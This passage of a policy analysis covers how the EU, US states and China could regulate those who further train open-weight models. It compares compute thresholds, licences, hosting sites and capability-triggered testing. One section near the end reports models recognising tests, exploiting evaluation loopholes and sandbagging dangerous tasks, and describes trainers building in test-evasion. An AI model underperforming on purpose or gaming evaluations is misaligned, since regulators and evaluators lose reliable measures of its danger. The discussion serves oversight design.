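- *Add no new rules*, but clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This is cheap and quick, but may not change what anyone does.

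The case for regulating only R is weaker when the model's weights are open. R's possible duties include vetting the people who want to fine-tune its model, monitoring what they train on and capping how much training they do. R can do these things only while the model stays on its own servers, and Williams and colleagues, who list these duties, acknowledge that many of the measures would be impractical for open models. R could still test its base model, leave a safety buffer, write licence terms and share its test results with T. That list is much shorter, which strengthens the case for giving T some duties too.

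They recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance now for both original developers and later trainers. When a government regulates original developers, they say, it should require them to consider later training in their risk assessments. It should then monitor what later trainers do, and put duties on some of them if modified models still cause enough harm.

Waiting for harm is the weakest part of this plan. Williams and colleagues themselves found surprisingly few verified cases, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. A regulator who waits for clear evidence might therefore wait a long time. That may be tolerable for frequent, smaller harms, where the regulator can learn from early cases, but it would be terrible to learn that the rules were too weak only after a pandemic.

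### Medicines and aircraft

Other industries already have rules for people who change someone else's product. A company that wants to sell a generic medicine must show that it is equivalent to the original. In the United States, for example, the generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer that changes a licensed medicine need only notify the regulator of a minor change but must get approval for a major one.

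Aircraft need a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. Someone who modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, even if they have no connection to the manufacturer. A company that adds winglets to save fuel, for instance, must test how they affect the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

Williams and colleagues draw on both industries, but the aircraft rules are closer to T's situation. A generic drug maker must show that its product matches the original, whereas T trains the model to make it different. The winglet company, like T, wants to improve the product, and it must show that the improved version is still safe.

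Both comparisons start from a product that a regulator has already approved. R's base model usually has no such approval, so T has no agreed standard to measure its own version against. Also, nobody can take every copy of T's model out of use the way an aviation authority can ground a dangerous aircraft.

### When T would have duties

Williams and colleagues also sketch a way to decide which later trainers to regulate. The rules must already cover R's original model. T then has duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had some other reason to think its training could have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Such a reason might be a warning from R, much better scores on tasks relevant to dangerous fields, or heavy use of compute. They suggest setting a high compute threshold for T at first, such as 10 percent of the one that applies to R.

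T would have to register with an authority and show either that its changes hadn't made the risk unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

If the rules used the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, T would have no duties in the small case, even if T's model could help someone make a weapon, because R's base is below the threshold. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model might in theory become too dangerous after enhancement. They exclude such models because they want duties on later trainers to support the existing rules, not extend them to more models.

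In the large case, R's model does fall under the rules. T hasn't removed safeguards, since a base model has few, so its duties depend on the other grounds for imposing them. T used 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the 10^24 FLOP that makes up ten percent of the European threshold, and exactly ten percent of the California threshold. A small change in T's training plan could therefore take it below the California figure, although a warning from R or a high score in a dangerous field could still bring it under the rules.

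### Europe's one-third rule

The EU already places duties on some later trainers. Under the AI Act, a developer's duties fall on the model's "provider". The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. The basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

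For the two worked cases, a third comes to

small case: 3.3×10^24 / 3 = 1.1×10^24 FLOP

large case: 3×10^26 / 3 = 10^26 FLOP

T used 1.7×10^23 FLOP in the small case and 10^25 in the large one, about 15 percent and 10 percent of these figures, so T is not a provider in either case. Few trainers go over a third, although Cursor did with Composer 2, a coding model it built on someone else's open-weight model.

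RL that used a third of the base model's training compute would also cost more than a third as much as that training. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, RL with 1.1×10^24 FLOP would cost between about $3 million and $13 million. DeepSeek's training of V3, including pretraining, cost about $5.6 million. T could therefore spend more on its training than R spent on the base model and still not become a provider.

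T can also do more training without duties when R's model is larger. In the large case, T could use almost 10^26 FLOP, nearly ten times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Yet further training is most likely to produce something dangerous when the base model is already very strong.

The European Commission might argue that T had significantly changed the model with much less than a third of the original compute, since that threshold is only an indicative criterion. R1-Zero's training took less than 4 percent as many GPU-hours as V3-Base's, and it would be strange not to call its gain in mathematics a significant change in capabilities. But T could point to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", that is, when they use more than a third of the original compute.

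#### When T doesn't know R's compute

The result changes if T doesn't know how much compute R used and can't estimate it. The law firm Freshfields explains that T should then use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if R's model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The table also includes a single fixed threshold from the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported in Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

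| | Line in the small case | T's 1.7×10^23 FLOP | Line in the large case | T's 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A third of R's compute | 1.1×10^24 | Below | 10^26 | Below |
| R's compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 | 5 times the line | 3.3×10^24 | 3 times the line |
| Commission's draft | 3×10^21 | 57 times the line | 3×10^21 | Over 3,000 times the line |

So T has no duties if R publishes its compute, but becomes a provider in both cases if R keeps it secret and T can't work it out. What R discloses has nothing to do with how dangerous T's model is, though the rule does usefully encourage T to choose a well-documented base. For V3-Base, anyone can estimate the compute from the published parameter and token counts, so the fallback wouldn't apply.

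The draft would have made T a provider in both cases, but it would also have made many much smaller trainers providers. RL with 3×10^21 FLOP costs roughly $9,000 to $35,000. The final guidelines exempt those smaller trainers, but they also exempt T. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the fallback figures as if they were the ordinary thresholds. That would make T a provider even when R's compute is known, which conflicts with the Commission's FAQ.

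#### What a provider must do

The Future of Life Institute explains that if T becomes a provider, it would normally have to provide documentation, a summary of its training data and a copyright policy, covering only its own modification. But if R's model poses systemic risk, T must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

In the small case, T would therefore only have to do paperwork, and wouldn't have to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon. In the large case, T would have to evaluate its model properly, but only if it had used ten times as much compute as it did, assuming it knows R's figure.

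T's duties don't necessarily replace R's. The original provider and the modifier may both have to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. R is also responsible for any later training it does itself. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

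In the large case, the enhanced model therefore remains subject to R's duties if R does the RL itself, but if T does the same training independently, T has no provider's duty to evaluate the result. R should have considered such training in its own risk assessment, but R never sees T's finished model.

### California's SB 53

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under all three laws, compute used for later reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, but it is less clear whether a later trainer's total includes the compute the original developer used to train the base model.

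AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On this definition alone, T's model in the large case, with a total of 3.1×10^26 FLOP, appears to be a frontier model.

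However, the duties fall on a "frontier developer", someone who trained a frontier model, or began to, and for that model "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. T used 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. On the most natural reading, R's run counts towards the total for T's model but not towards the computing power T has used, so T would have no duties as a frontier developer.

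People wouldn't normally say that T "used" computing power that R had bought and finished with before T downloaded anything. Someone could argue that T did, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the way the law counts a model's compute, which includes the original run. In the small case, the total is only about 3.5 percent of the threshold, so T has no duties under either reading.

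Most of the duties also depend on revenue. Any frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- respect the law's protections for whistleblowers.

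A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of the transparency and reporting rules, but only from large frontier developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue thresholds.

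So even if a court counted R's run towards T's total, a start-up T would owe only the general duties, which include a basic report on its model, and would face no civil penalty for skipping that report. A university R with a very large base would be in much the same position.

SB 53 does more to cover T's training through duties on R. It defines deploying a model to include making it available to others for "modification", so publishing the weights counts as deployment. A large R must assess the catastrophic risks that this deployment could materially contribute to. These arguably include risks from what later trainers do, although the law doesn't mention worst-case fine-tuning.

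California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word, so T probably has no duties there either. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties, which again apply only to large frontier developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million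 for later ones. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research.

The original New York act covered more later trainers because it also applied to models made by distillation from a frontier model, but the amendment dropped this provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The provision was useful because a later trainer who trains a small model on a frontier model's answers uses far too little compute to reach the compute threshold.

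In a statement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its knowledge. This suggests that R may sometimes have to report an incident involving T's version. But R can only report what it learns, and with open weights that may be very little.

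Illinois's SB 315 also counts later reinforcement learning toward the compute total, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains, and puts its heavier duties on large developers. They must publish a risk framework from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not require, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

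The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May while the bill was before the state's Senate, would not have treated R as the frontier developer of T's version if T was unaffiliated with R. T would have been the frontier developer of that version if T met the definition.

This transfer of duties from R to T could have left a gap. In the large case, the proposal removes R's responsibility for T's version. If only T's own 10^25 FLOP counts, T doesn't meet the definition, and T's model has no frontier developer. A transfer rule needs to specify whose compute counts, or keep R responsible until T takes over.

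The engrossed version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, has no such clause. It also lacks California's phrase about what the developer "has used". It covers a person who trains a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the threshold, counting the original run. That wording would make it easier to treat T as a frontier developer in the large case.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. It says only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If some of those have open weights, many more people could be in T's position in the large case.

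### A company, an individual and a group

Whether a duty on T would work depends heavily on who T is.

*A large company* is the best candidate for these duties. It has staff who can run tests, customers who might ask for the results and assets that a regulator can fine. It would probably comply with a clear rule, but the current thresholds may not impose any duties on it. If it knows R's compute, a company with billions in revenue could do T's training in the large case without becoming a provider in Europe. The same training probably wouldn't make it a frontier developer in California.

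Companies could also avoid a threshold by stopping just below it or splitting the work. Suppose three companies train a model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to the compute already used. The final model has used 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times as much compute as the original, but no company exceeds a one-third threshold if each compares its own training with the model it received. Regulators could add up the compute when the companies work together, but that would be harder to justify if they were unconnected and each improved the last published version.

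*An anonymous individual* is much harder to regulate. Even in the small case, the training is expensive for one person, so this T is rich or has a backer. A regulator could order T to test the model, but wouldn't know where to send the order. A duty might still influence someone who uses a pseudonym but wants a good reputation or hopes to start a company later, though it wouldn't deter someone training the model for an attack.

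*A group of volunteers* may have no single member who controls the run or uses much compute, for example if 300 people in 40 countries pool their computers. In New York, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could add up everyone's contribution. In Europe, Freshfields says that the provider of a model built by a collaborative is typically the coordinator, but may be the collaborative itself.

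These rules establish who T is legally, but enforcement remains difficult. The coordinator may have no money or live in a country that won't cooperate. In New York, the group would pay no civil penalty under the act unless its revenue was above $500 million. If regulators pursue the coordinator personally, later groups will have a good reason to operate without one.

A duty on T is therefore worthwhile when T is a company, since companies probably do much of the most expensive later training. But it can't replace R's test, because the trainers most likely to ignore the duty are also the ones R can't identify in advance, and the release of R's base model is the last point at which a regulator knows whom to ask.

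### Restrictions that disappear along the way

R could also put duties on T through the licence for the weights. The licence could forbid certain uses and require T to pass the same terms on to anyone who takes T's version. But many developers of modified models drop such terms.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about 2 million models on Hugging Face and traced how licences change as people build on one another's work. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to give recipients a copy of the agreement. Models built on Gemma that carried a different licence most often used Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such provisions. Restrictions on commercial use also tended to disappear from later versions.

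Some of this could be carelessness, since a developer may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the old one. The study recorded what people put on their model pages, which doesn't settle their legal position. Google's terms still bind T even if T's page says "MIT". But U, or the next trainer, sees only that page and may honestly believe there are no restrictions.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes an automatic check for this. The check compares the licences along a chain of models and marks the chain as incompatible if, for example, a Responsible AI Licence, which forbids harmful uses, is followed by a licence outside that family. A hosting site could run the same check when someone uploads a model and ask them to correct the licence. The correction would restore the licence's wording but wouldn't ensure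 that anyone complied with it.

Other information gets lost too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that model cards, the pages that describe a model, get shorter from one generation to the next and use much more automatically generated text. If T's page omits the amount of compute R used or R's test results, the next trainer can't work out a third of the original compute and may miss a warning R wrote.

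A duty in legislation doesn't disappear when someone changes a licence, but it depends on T knowing where its model came from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* treats better documents and licences as only part of the answer, alongside technical ways to detect misuse, enforcement and suitable laws.

### Hosting sites

If regulators can't find T, they might be able to act through the companies T relies on. The most visible are hosting sites such as Hugging Face. T probably downloads R's base model from one of these sites and publishes its own version there, where U may find it by searching.

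Current law places few duties on hosts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's amended act. Williams and colleagues mention that governments could encourage hosts to adopt guidance, but leave the question of regulating hosts to future research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further, arguing that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms.

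A host could ask anyone who uploads a modified model to name the base, describe the training and estimate how much compute it used. If the base is one of the strongest available, the host could also ask for test results and delay downloads until someone has reviewed them. The host would have to limit these extra checks to those few bases, because it couldn't test every upload among millions of models.

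Hosts could also keep better records. Under EU food law, a business must be able to identify who supplied it with a product and whom it supplied. A host that did this for powerful models could warn everyone who had downloaded T's version when someone found a dangerous ability in it. Honest users would appreciate the warning, but U would ignore it and keep the file.

The weakness is that T can publish elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that closing access to open models can move the problem to places that are harder to see and govern, which is a risk if the large sites become very strict. But a model that U can find only through a private link will have fewer users than one on the front page of Hugging Face, and a delay of a few weeks gives R or a regulator time to test it.

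Hosts haven't shown much interest in this role so far. CBS News found many models on Hugging Face that had their refusals removed and were listed under a name that openly described the change. A model with enhanced abilities is harder to spot because its name need not suggest any danger.

### Rented chips and training services

Hosts can act only after T has finished training, but the companies that rent out chips can act earlier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for control at the chip level because weights are files that spread instantly, much like encryption software, while chips are physical objects that can be counted and inspected.

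In the small case, T would probably rent a few hundred chips for a couple of weeks. A cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but normally not what they are training. T's job would look much like other customers' routine work, so the company couldn't pick it out by size alone.

A cloud company could still check who its customers are. EU rules on chemicals that people can use to make explosives require sellers to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could vet the people who modify their models in a similar way. A releaser of open weights can't do this, but a cloud company could check the identity of anyone who rents more than about 10^23 FLOP of computing, without having to judge the training. If T's model later turned out to be dangerous, a regulator could at least find out who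 had rented the computing.

A service that runs the training for its customers, such as Tinker, could do more. T sends its data to the provider, which could in principle notice that T is rewarding a model for correct answers about growing pathogens, and stop the run. But honest customers would also have to show the provider their data, which a hospital or a security firm might refuse to do.

T could avoid these checks by splitting its training between cloud companies, renting chips in a country without such rules or buying its own. The 300 volunteers wouldn't need to rent anything. Monitoring chips could also become a tool for censorship, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* would require any restriction to have approval from several countries, public logs, independent audits and an expiry date.

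Identity checks would catch T most reliably when its training run is large, since few companies can supply enough chips for 10^25 FLOP, but a regulator could probably find that T anyway. The checks would add more when the run is small, by making it harder for T to stay anonymous. However, they would then have to cover jobs costing a few hundred thousand dollars, including those of a great many ordinary businesses, universities and start-ups.

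## Rules triggered by capability instead of compute

In the small case, T's finished model has used only about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A rule based on FLOP will not cover it, however dangerous T has made it. A capability trigger depends on test results instead. Once a model reached a stated level of capability, whoever was responsible for it might have to test it further, release it in stages or keep the weights private.

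### Three versions of the trigger

A law that says "test the model" could mean three different things:

- An *as-released trigger* applies to a new model in the form its developer is about to publish.
- An *after-RL trigger* applies to that model after the developer has put a private copy through a standard RL run, with a method and budget set in advance.
- An *in-circulation trigger* applies to any version that people can download, and puts the duties on whoever published that version.

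Suppose the law sets a threshold of 50 percent on a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. In the small case, R's base model scores 30 percent before reasoning RL and 55 percent after it, whether R or T does the training.

| Trigger | What counts | Score | Who has duties | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As-released | R's base | 30% | Nobody | |
| After-RL | R's private copy after RL | 55% | R | Before R publishes the base |
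| In-circulation | T's version | 55% | T | Before T publishes, if T has to test first; otherwise when someone tests its version |

An as-released trigger would cover T only if the law treated T's version as a new model with its own developer, which the compute rules in Europe and California mostly don't. It would also give R a bad incentive, because R would exceed the capability threshold if it did the RL itself and published the result, but could avoid the rule by publishing the raw base model and leaving the RL to others.

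A legislature could try to fix this by lowering the threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open-weight models because strangers can modify them and nobody can supervise their use. A threshold of 25 percent would cover R's base, but it would also cover a base that starts at 30 percent and never gets past 35, and it would miss one that starts at 20 and reaches 60. In the Countdown experiment, two models that started weak responded very differently to the same RL.

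Another fix is to allow more attempts. If every task were equally hard for the base, a second attempt at each would raise its score from 30 to 51 percent, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Real tasks vary, so the score would rise more slowly, but with a few hundred attempts R could easily be over the threshold. More attempts would reveal abilities the base rarely shows, but not what T could add with new training data. The rule would also cover some bases that nobody could make reliable.

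So only the after-RL trigger makes R answer for later gains as such. The in-circulation trigger applies to T without counting FLOP, and treats a $300,000 run and a $30 million run alike if they produce equally capable models. It would also cover a model that T made by distillation. But it imposes no duty on R, whose base model still scores 30 percent.

### Why compute is a worse guide than it was

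Legislators chose compute because it used to track ability fairly well. Models trained with ten times as much compute were generally much better, and nobody could get the improvement without using the extra compute. RL that needs little compute breaks that link. In the small case, T adds hardly any compute but takes the model from well below the pass mark to above it.

The link between compute and capability has also weakened across developers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports, using Epoch AI's estimates, that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10^26 FLOP. The largest used about 2×10^25, including Kimi K3, which had come close to the best closed models. The strongest Chinese open-weight models therefore used no more than about a fifth of California's threshold, though some exceeded the European one.

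Counting parameters isn't much better than counting compute, because a developer can choose the number of parameters and keep it just below a threshold. ChinaTalk does prefer parameters to FLOP as a measure of the Chinese frontier, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often build very large models that activate only a small part for each token.

Compute still helps identify which models are worth testing. DeepSeek's experiments with small models suggest that RL improves weak base models much less than strong ones, and no one has shown that it can bring a base model trained with 10^22 FLOP to the frontier.

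### Designation in Europe

Under binding EU law, the Commission can already designate models below the compute threshold based on their capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider of a designated model must then meet the full set of evaluation and security duties.

The criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered users. The criterion on evaluations includes how readily the model adapts to "new, distinct tasks". The Commission could use that to consider what RL would do to a base model, which would bring designation close to an after-RL trigger. But the annex doesn't require an RL run or set a minimum score.

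In the small case, the Commission would probably act late. R's base is below the threshold, so R doesn't have to notify anyone before publishing it, and the Commission may not learn of the base's potential until T's version appears. If it then designated the base, R would have to evaluate a model it can no longer withdraw.

Designating T's version instead leaves it unclear who its provider is, because T used far too little compute to count as one under the one-third rule. Europe can therefore designate a model based on its capabilities, but whether that designation binds T still depends on how much compute T used.

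### China's framework and its draft export limits

China has three relevant initiatives, and only a small part of them is binding.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The previous year's edition introduced grading by risk (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*), and version 3.0 has five risk levels (OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*). It emphasizes matching safety measures to the level of risk, with companies assessing themselves, outsiders verifying the results and regulators making spot checks (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

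The framework isn't law. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson described it as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). It could still matter, because such frameworks feed into national standards and then into rules for each industry, according to OhmyNews. It is only partly a capability trigger, because it grades much more than ability, including political and social risks. The rules that matter most for T may come later. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the standards body has started drafting rules for how people release and reuse open models.

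Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter rules for stronger open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented to a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would only have to file basic models with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and in principle developers wouldn't openly release models that bear on national security.

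Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or to find flaws in computer systems. Because inclusion depends on what people could do with the weights, the proposal resembles an after-RL trigger. But nearly all strong coding models can find some software flaws, so the rule would need a minimum capability threshold to avoid banning most of them.

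Neither proposal was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. Webster (2026) argued the same month in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hadn't yet decided where to draw the line.

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's analysis published two days after that deadline, still treats the new bans and licences as proposals. A registration requirement took effect at once, so exporters of the listed technologies have to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad or let a foreign company take control of it.

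The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and require a licence for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, as 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report. It would also require a licence for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
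- a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

ChinaTalk and JT&N treat these as tests for large models in general. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead links the last two to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger security or the economy if leaked. On that reading, the draft would cover far fewer models.

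If R is Chinese, its base in the large case is over the compute line. In the small case, R would need a licence only if its base ranked in the top ten for something like performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A Chinese T could also need a licence if its training raised R's base into one of these top tens, even though T used very little compute. Here the draft works like an in-circulation trigger, but it wouldn't apply to a T outside China who has already downloaded the base.

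The limits would also do little to stop open releases. The ministry plans to issue automatic licences, more or less on application, to developers who publish AI technology openly, and it excludes technology that is already public. 谢 and 黄 report that providing a restricted model through an online service wouldn't count as exporting it. Through automatic licences, the government would learn what developers are publishing, but no one would have to test what a later trainer could make of it. A ban would have more effect, because prohibited technology can't get a licence. But JT&N notes that the proposed cyber bans concern uses against sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure. A general base model wouldn't obviously fall under them, even if RL could make it good at such attacks.

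### Company tiers

Several companies have their own capability triggers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the risk frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode, the three tiers that DeepSeek published in December 2026 depend partly on how a model compares with competing models.

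Tse and colleagues wrote the private policy closest to an after-RL trigger, a framework that sorts open-weight models into green, yellow and red zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights in full. A model qualifies only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the base model and likely modifications of it, such as versions fine-tuned to do harm. In the yellow zone the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone the developer suspends it. If RL would take R's base over a danger threshold, the base doesn't belong in the green zone, regardless of how it scores without RL.

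Companies can change these policies, and a rival can ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Law can make a company's own tiers more binding. California already requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each developer still decides what to put in its framework.

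### Scores near the pass mark

A rule with a pass mark needs a reliable score. Suppose the hacking test has 100 tasks, and T's version would succeed on 55 percent of such tasks in the long run. The standard error of its score is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. In about 95 percent of tests the score would fall between 45 and 65, and there is a chance of roughly 13 percent that it would come out below 50. If T could take the test five times with new tasks each time and report only the lowest score, it would have about an even chance of escaping.

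A test with 1,000 tasks cuts the standard error to 1.6 points, and T's chance of scoring below 50 to less than 1 in 1,000. A test that large is feasible for hacking exercises that a program can mark. It is harder in biology, where experts have to write the questions and sometimes grade the answers.

The law could also specify who bears the uncertainty in the test results. If a developer had to show that its model was probably below the threshold, the model would need to score about 40 or less on a 100-task test, and the developer could ask for a longer test if it wanted a fairer result. Either way, the developer should have to report every attempt at the test.

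The RL training is a larger source of error for the after-RL trigger. Khatri and colleagues found that one technical detail can noticeably change the highest score a training method reaches, so two honest developers could train the same base model and get scores on opposite sides of the threshold. A regulator would have to specify the training method and update it as better ones appear.

Webster also points out that when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do, a skilled security team with a great deal of computing power had been using it. Someone without that team might achieve much less, so a test score isn't a direct measure of danger. This is a good reason to state whom the test is meant to represent. For biology, the threshold might be whether the model helps novices succeed at a task they would otherwise fail. For hacking, it might be what a small criminal group could do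 with a rented server.

### When every new model passes

As models improve, a fixed score threshold eventually stops distinguishing between them. If most new base models score 90 percent on a test after RL, a threshold of 50 percent covers nearly every developer. That is the right result if models become dangerous at 50 percent. But if the regulator chose the test because models scored poorly on it in 2026, the high scores may only mean that the test is out of date. Published test questions also end up in training data, so a high score can come from memorized answers.

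Relative marks avoid this, since there is always a top ten. The EU's criterion of capabilities that match the most advanced models is also relative. But U can still do as much harm with T's version after ten better models push it out of the rankings. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as planning to remove technologies from its export-control catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a rule meant to limit weapons risk should relax only when defences have improved.

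A regulator could set the threshold at a fixed level of danger, such as "can break into a typical hospital network without expert help", and commission new tasks each year to test for it. This is more work than reading a public ranking, and people will argue over whether the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A low score is misleading if the model behaves differently in real use. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might do worse than it could on a dangerous task because it recognises that it is being tested.

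A trainer could also cause this on purpose. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Similarly, T could train its model to fail tasks that look like the official ones and do well on everything else. If the weights are open, a regulator can at least download the same file as U, run its own unpublished tasks and fine-tune the model to see whether the score jumps.

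A trigger based on capability after RL has an advantage here. RL rewards success, so a model that performs below its ability on only some attempts will tend to stop doing so during training. If it fails every attempt this way, RL has no success to reinforce, and the tester would first need to show it some worked examples.

### Who has to take the test

Capability triggers have a problem that better tests can't fix. T doesn't know whether its model is over the threshold until someone tests it. If the law gives duties only to people whose models are over the threshold, T has a good reason not to find out. The duty to test therefore has to depend on something other than the test score.

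*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes the best argument for keeping compute thresholds. It defends them as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer must take. Compute is easy to measure and hard to disguise, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can calculate it before training starts.

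The last of these matters a great deal for R because a capability score comes after R has trained the base model, when it is too late to filter the pretraining data. If R knows from its compute budget that the model will have to be tested after RL, it can choose its data accordingly.

In the small case, a filter at 10^25 FLOP covers neither R nor T. The filter could be lower if the only duty it triggered were testing. At 10^24, R would have to run the after-RL test before publishing. T would also be covered if its total included R's compute, as it should, because T's model contains the results of R's training.

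Counting R's compute would also cover everyone who briefly fine-tunes a strong base model. The rule could exempt later training below 10^22 FLOP. T's run is 17 times larger than this limit and costs between about $300,000 and $2 million, so RL at the limit would cost roughly $18,000 to $120,000. Most hobbyists would be exempt. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers might still fall below both thresholds, so the regulator should be able to designate individual models for regulation, as the European Commission can.

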